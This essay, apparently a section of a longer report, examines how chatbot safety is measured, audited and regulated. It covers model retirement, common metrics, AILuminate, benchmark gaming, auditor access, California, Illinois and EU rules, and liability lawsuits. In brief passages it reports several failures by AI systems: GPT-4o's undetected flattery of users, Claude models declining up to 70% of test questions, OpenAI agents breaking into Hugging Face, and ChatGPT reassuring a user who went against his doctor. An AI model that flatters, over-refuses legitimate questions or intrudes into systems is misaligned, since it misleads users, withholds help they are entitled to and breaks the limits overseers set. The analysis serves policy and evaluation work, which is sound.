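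OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but quickly restored it for paying users after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, when by its own count only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and some were attached enough to try to rebuild it. A developer that withdraws a model because people depend on it too much will cause the most distress to the people it is trying to protect. Giving them notice and support reduces the shock but prolongs their exposure, so it suits a planned retirement better than an emergency.

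When a developer shuts down a model, products that other businesses have built on it may stop working. If one of those products supports an emergency service, people could die. O'Brien and colleagues want such customers to keep a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. During an emergency, the developer could keep these customers connected while cutting off everyone else. It should also write exceptions into its contracts, because a developer that has promised to keep the service running 99.9% of the time might otherwise restore a dangerous model too soon.

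A developer that withdraws a model may also lose customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues mention one remedy, a mutual insurance fund like those shipowners use, which would cover part of members' losses when they have to withdraw a model. The fund would need strict rules to avoid paying for careless launches.

None of this helps once people have downloaded a model's weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework because its restrictions would be largely unenforceable. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it, and it no longer sees the conversations in which the old one fails. Companies that rent out computing power could cut off some large services running a faulty copy, but not a copy on somebody's laptop. The days-to-contain term in the exposure formula therefore has no upper limit.

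## Common metrics, outside audits and the law

A developer can test, stage and monitor a release carefully and still publish failure rates that can't be compared with a rival's, because the two count different failures or catch different shares of them. Suppose developer A reports 40 dangerous answers per 100,000, developer B reports 60, and neither's grader raises false alarms. A counts only answers that could seriously injure someone, and its grader catches half of them, so its true rate is 80. B counts every dangerous answer, half of which could seriously injure someone, and its grader catches 90%. Under A's definition, B's true rate is 60 × 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 33. B's product gives answers that could seriously injure someone less than half as often as A's, although its published rate is higher.

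### What developers would have to agree on

Two developers' safety figures are comparable only if both use the same:

1. definition of the failure
2. denominator (claims, answers, conversations or users)
3. sample of conversations
4. grader, with known rates of misses and false alarms
5. severity scale
6. threshold, if they report a pass instead of a rate
7. date, because products and users' questions both change

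The tests published so far agree on very little of this:

| | False information | Harmful medical advice | Manipulation, flattery and dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | Partly: a false claim counts, but testers differ on poor sourcing | Partly: under-triage has a clear meaning, but scales differ | No |
| Denominator | No | No | No |
| Sample | No | No: several teams have reused one set of 60 cases | No |
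| Grader | No | Partly: doctors usually set the right answer | No |
| Severity scale | No | Partly: levels of urgency, but no weights for errors | No |
| Threshold | No | No | No |
| Date | No | No | No |

Medicine has made the most progress toward common metrics because doctors had scales of urgency long before chatbots. But even basic terms vary. For example, Gipiškis and colleagues use "risk source" to mean roughly the same thing as "hazard" in some international standards.

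Setting the missing thresholds is partly a moral problem. In older branches of engineering, a company can often look up an acceptable level of risk in a standard that legislators have approved. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI has no such standard, and argue that a developer's managers or safety engineers should not decide alone how much risk society will accept.

### AILuminate, system cards and public conversations

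The most developed common test is AILuminate. It comes from the AI Verify Foundation, which Singapore's government set up, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. *AILuminate* (2025) introduces version 1.0, which covers 12 hazards, including self-harm and "specialized advice" on subjects such as health and elections. Each system answers about 12,000 hidden prompts, roughly 1,000 per hazard, and a group of language models flags the answers that break the rules. The system then gets one of five grades. "Excellent" means that fewer than 0.1% of its answers broke the rules. The other four depend on how it compares with a reference system built from openly available models. "Poor", for example, means more than three times as many violations as the reference.

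AILuminate standardizes most of the seven items for its users, but its grades count a mild violation and a deadly one equally. Even if a system produces no violations on 1,000 prompts, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 0.3%, three times the limit for "Excellent", so the test can't establish that grade for an individual hazard. Because the prompts are single messages that try to provoke bad answers, the test also provides little evidence about ordinary factual errors, missed emergencies or dependence.

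Developers publish far more detail in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. But each company writes its own tests and changes them between models. One remedy is for companies to run one another's tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in the summer of 2025. OpenAI's hallucination tests showed a difference between the two companies' models more clearly than either company's own system cards could have. Anthropic's Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models declined far fewer and gave more wrong answers.

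Public chat data such as WildChat could provide a shared sample, although its conversations are old and few of them involve tools.

### How a fixed metric goes wrong

Once a score affects sales or a launch, developers have a reason to raise it by any means available. They can train a model on the test questions or close copies of them, or submit a different version from the one they release. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick in LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes, that it had tuned for conversation and that differed from the one it released to the public.

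Keeping some test questions hidden makes it harder for a developer to train on the test, and can reveal when one has. Suppose a model fails 1% of 1,000 public questions and 5% of 1,000 hidden ones of the same kind and difficulty. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the developer has probably trained on the public questions, perhaps by accident. Testers should also use ordinary customer accounts that the developer can't identify, so that it can't treat them differently from other customers.

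Hidden questions leak over time because the developer's servers receive every prompt, so testers also need to replace the questions. Replacing them makes scores harder to compare between years, as the swings in NewsGuard's monthly figures suggest. Testers can correct for this by running an old, unchanged model on both sets. If it fails 6% of last year's questions and 9% of this year's, the new set is harder. A new model that fails 7% of this year's questions is therefore an improvement on the old one, even though the old one failed only 6% of last year's.

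Rotation does not address failures outside the test, such as GPT-4o's flattery, which OpenAI's launch tests missed. A common metric could make this worse by leading every developer to neglect the same failures. One response is to reserve part of each round for problems that users, clinicians and journalists have recently reported, and to publish those results without a pass mark until testers understand them.

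A company that sets its own safety limit can choose one that its current model already meets. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) announced a law built on published safety frameworks, but large developers write those frameworks themselves. Such a law can punish a company for breaking its own promise, but the company can avoid punishment by promising little. An outside body could set the limit instead, but it would need the developers' data to know which limits are achievable.

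### What auditors can and cannot see

What an auditor can establish depends mostly on access:

| Access | What the auditor can check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The public app | Whether a failure can happen | How often it happens to users |
| The candidate model | The failure rate on the auditor's own prompts | Whether those prompts resemble real use |
| Internal reports and staff | Whether the company followed its own procedures | Failures nobody at the company looked for |
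| A random sample of real conversations | The failure rate in use and the grader's mistakes | What happened to the users afterwards |

*SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a draft audit law, explains the weakness of the first row. Anyone can check a calculator by its answers, but it is nearly impossible to tell from a college admissions program's decisions alone how it weighs essays against grades.

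The analysis also describes Anthropic's proposal for mandatory evaluations. Evaluators would see unredacted risk reports, use the company's most capable models and question staff. They could publish criticisms, subject to limits on confidential information. This is generous access for studying weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, which are among the proposal's main concerns. But the listed access does not include users' conversations, so evaluators could not check a claim about how often ordinary people get dangerous answers.

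To check such a claim, the auditor has to regrade conversations. Suppose a developer's grader flags 100 of a million answers as dangerous. The auditor's doctors agree with 70 of the 100, then read 10,000 of the unflagged answers and find one more dangerous answer. At that rate, the grader would have missed about 100 in the full million, for a total of about 170. But because the estimate rests on one case, the 95% confidence interval for the missed failures runs from about 3 to 560. The auditor should therefore oversample conversations about chest pain, medicines and self-harm, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. To protect privacy, the auditor could read conversations on the developer's premises after software has removed names.

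Auditors may also depend on the company they are investigating. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits to investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article republished by Senator Jerry McNerney's office. The model METR used came from the same family as one that took part in the attack. An auditor that can't afford its own computing needs the company's cooperation to finish the investigation, though this doesn't show that METR's findings were biased. A levy on all large developers, paid into a common fund, would make auditors less dependent on the companies they investigate.

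### Audit laws and the White House accord

The recent American audit measures were mostly not designed for everyday harm:

| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Does it reach everyday consumer harm? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Passed; takes effect January 1, 2027 | It could, but developers need not take part |
| California AB 1405 | Passed; auditor registry due by January 1, 2029 | Only if another law calls for the audit |
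| Illinois SB 315 | Passed; takes effect January 1, 2027, with audits from 2028 | No |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026; voluntary | Its reported terms set no consumer standard |

California's SB 813 creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. A state agency must publish criteria for choosing them by January 1, 2028. They can charge the companies they assess, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The law covers risks from AI systems in general, so one organisation could specialise in medical advice and another in emotional dependence. But it doesn't require developers to hire one, and *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, describes the framework as voluntary.

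From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 allows only registered auditors to offer or carry out the audits it covers (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. A stricter earlier draft barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The legislature also narrowed the definition of a covered audit in SB 813. An earlier version dealt with whether an AI system met minimum legal requirements for qualities such as safety and reliability, but the final version deals with the company's internal controls for complying with state law. A company with good controls could therefore pass even if its chatbot performs poorly.

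Illinois's SB 315 will require annual independent audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue and models above a certain size, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers must also publish reports on their models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these reports must state how far outside evaluators took part in the developer's risk assessments.

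But the audits concern catastrophic risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* defines this as a contribution to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon. If a chatbot's bad advice about chest pain contributed to 60 deaths in 60 separate conversations, the definition would almost certainly not cover them, even though the total exceeds 50. Legislators could cover such cases by adding a second test based on the total number of serious injuries from the same fault.

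The White House accord has the least force. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the heads of six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditors could examine medical advice or sycophancy if a company asked, but the accord doesn't legally require this. The accord is separate from the government's confidential framework for reviewing advanced models before release, which supports an executive order of June 2. On September 9, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to publish that framework. Without the text, outsiders can't tell whether the framework covers any consumer harm.

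### Rules that reach ordinary users

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or poverty. The ban on manipulation can apply even if the company did not intend the harm, but the technique must still be manipulative, deceptive or subliminal. A model that flatters users because of a training mistake might therefore fall outside this ban, even if it leads someone to stop taking their medicine.

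The Act also requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Gipiškis and colleagues explain that the Act presumes such risks in models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks they must always assess. The code focuses on manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers rather than of a single lonely user. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

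Stricter duties apply to "high-risk" uses, which include systems for triaging emergency patients. These duties would probably not cover a general chatbot whose developer does not intend it for triage. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

Companion chatbot laws come closer to addressing dependence. *Governor Newsom signs bills to further strengthen California's leadership in protecting children* (California Governor's Office, 2025) announced child-safety laws including SB 243 in October 2025. The law defines a companion chatbot broadly, as one that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol for suicidal users and remind known minors to take a break every three hours. Injured users can sue for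 at least $1,000 per violation. It is debatable whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, though many people use it as one.

The privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives July 1, 2027 as the law's effective date, but most of the law's duties began on January 1, 2026. On the later date, operators start sending the state annual reports that include how many times they referred users to crisis services. That count is a poor safety metric on its own, because it could double if more users are in distress, if the detector has improved, or if the detector now flags harmless text such as song lyrics. The state would learn more from the share of suicidal conversations in which the chatbot failed to make a referral.

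In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some software in 2016, including products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle and some that advise health professionals who can check the reasoning. The FDA revised its guidance on both exemptions in January 2026. Neither covers software that tells a member of the public whether chest pain is an emergency. But OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep it outside the device rules.

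The FDA can look beyond a disclaimer to how a company designs and markets its product. This could discourage useful measurement, because a developer that advertised "our chatbot recognises 98% of emergencies" would give the FDA evidence of a medical purpose, and could avoid doing so by publishing nothing. The FDA could remove this incentive by stating that publishing safety tests does not by itself make a chatbot a medical device.

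Regulators can also use ordinary consumer law to challenge the figures companies advertise. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted against Workado, which had claimed its detector of AI-written text was 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that the detector was only 53% accurate on general text, because Workado had built it for academic writing. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that presents a score on selected questions as its chatbot's everyday error rate.

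### Reporting and counting incidents

The laws also differ on how much harm makes an incident. Illinois will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, but its system focuses on catastrophic risk. Under the EU's AI Act, one death or one case of serious harm to health can count as a serious incident. The code of practice gives developers of the largest models ten days to report a death after learning that their model was involved. A death after bad medical advice is therefore much more likely to be reported to a regulator in Europe than in Illinois, provided the developer learns of it.

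Public databases collect AI incidents from the news. OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* is an entry about NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, with labels written by AI. The database distinguishes an incident, where harm has occurred, from a hazard, where it plausibly could. The 19 articles listed all describe the same test results, but 18 are labelled "incident" and one "hazard". No identified person had come to harm. A count of such entries mostly measures what journalists cover, and it has no denominator, so it can't show whether chatbots are becoming safer. The entries are more useful as a list of failures for testers to look for.

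### Lawsuits and liability

Courts can rule on a harmful answer even if nobody has agreed on a metric for it. Two lawsuits from 2026 would test this for medical advice. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive on July 22. According to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, he alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in the lungs. He also claims that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence and that OpenAI put engagement and profit ahead of safety. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is not meant to replace medical professionals.

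The other plaintiff, David Rosenthal of Washington, alleges that he was hospitalised with mental health problems soon after he began to consult ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*, published on October 16, reports his claims that it helped him choose medicines, gave him doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. The cases are newly filed, and no public ruling has settled these claims. A state law described by EPIC bars OpenAI from arguing in California that the AI acted by itself, but the company can still dispute what ChatGPT wrote, whether the advice was unreasonable and whether it caused the harm.

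Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. Suppose a fault raises the rate of an injury from 10 to 15 per million users. Of every 15 people injured, 10 would have been injured anyway, so the chance that the fault injured any one of them is one in three. Civil courts generally require a chance greater than one in two, so the fault would have to more than double the rate before statistics alone could win a case. A conversation in which the user wrote "I was about to call an ambulance" would be far better evidence that the fault caused that user's injury.

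Europe's new Product Liability Directive makes some claims against AI developers easier to prove. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. Injured people must prove a defect, the damage and a link between them, but not negligence. Medically recognised psychological harm counts as damage. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A chatbot already on the market may come under the new rules if its developer substantially changes it.

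The main uncertainty is whether a chatbot's bad answer is a defect in the software or only bad information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader suffered a toxic reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Chatbot developers will probably rely on this ruling. Claimants can answer that a chatbot's software produces the advice itself, while a newspaper only prints advice from a writer.

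Liability has some advantages over agreed metrics. A court doesn't need to foresee a failure, so it can respond to one that no standard test covers. Nor does anyone have to set a single threshold for every product. In negligence cases, American judges sometimes ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent:

cost of precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

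However, lawsuits give developers the right incentive only if most injured people can sue successfully. Suppose an average injury costs $1 million and one victim in 50 wins full compensation. The developer pays an average of $20,000 per injury, so it saves money by rejecting a safeguard that costs $30,000 for each injury prevented. Multiplying each award by 50 would correct this, but the US Supreme Court has indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. Liability also encourages developers to make their systems refuse questions, because people who would have benefited from an answer can't sue over a refusal.

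Developers may also measure less if plaintiffs can use their failure rates against them. While drafting SB 813, the legislature weakened the protection it offered developers against such use. An early version gave developers a defence against injury claims if an approved organisation had certified their model. A later version gave them only a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

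The full defence would have protected a developer even if the auditor had tested the wrong things. The final wording avoids that, but it gives companies little reason to volunteer for an audit. The rebuttable presumption was a better compromise, provided that a developer could claim it only for failures whose rates it had measured and published, and an auditor had checked those rates on real conversations. A company that tested its chatbot on questions about stroke but not asthma would then have no protection if an asthma patient sued.
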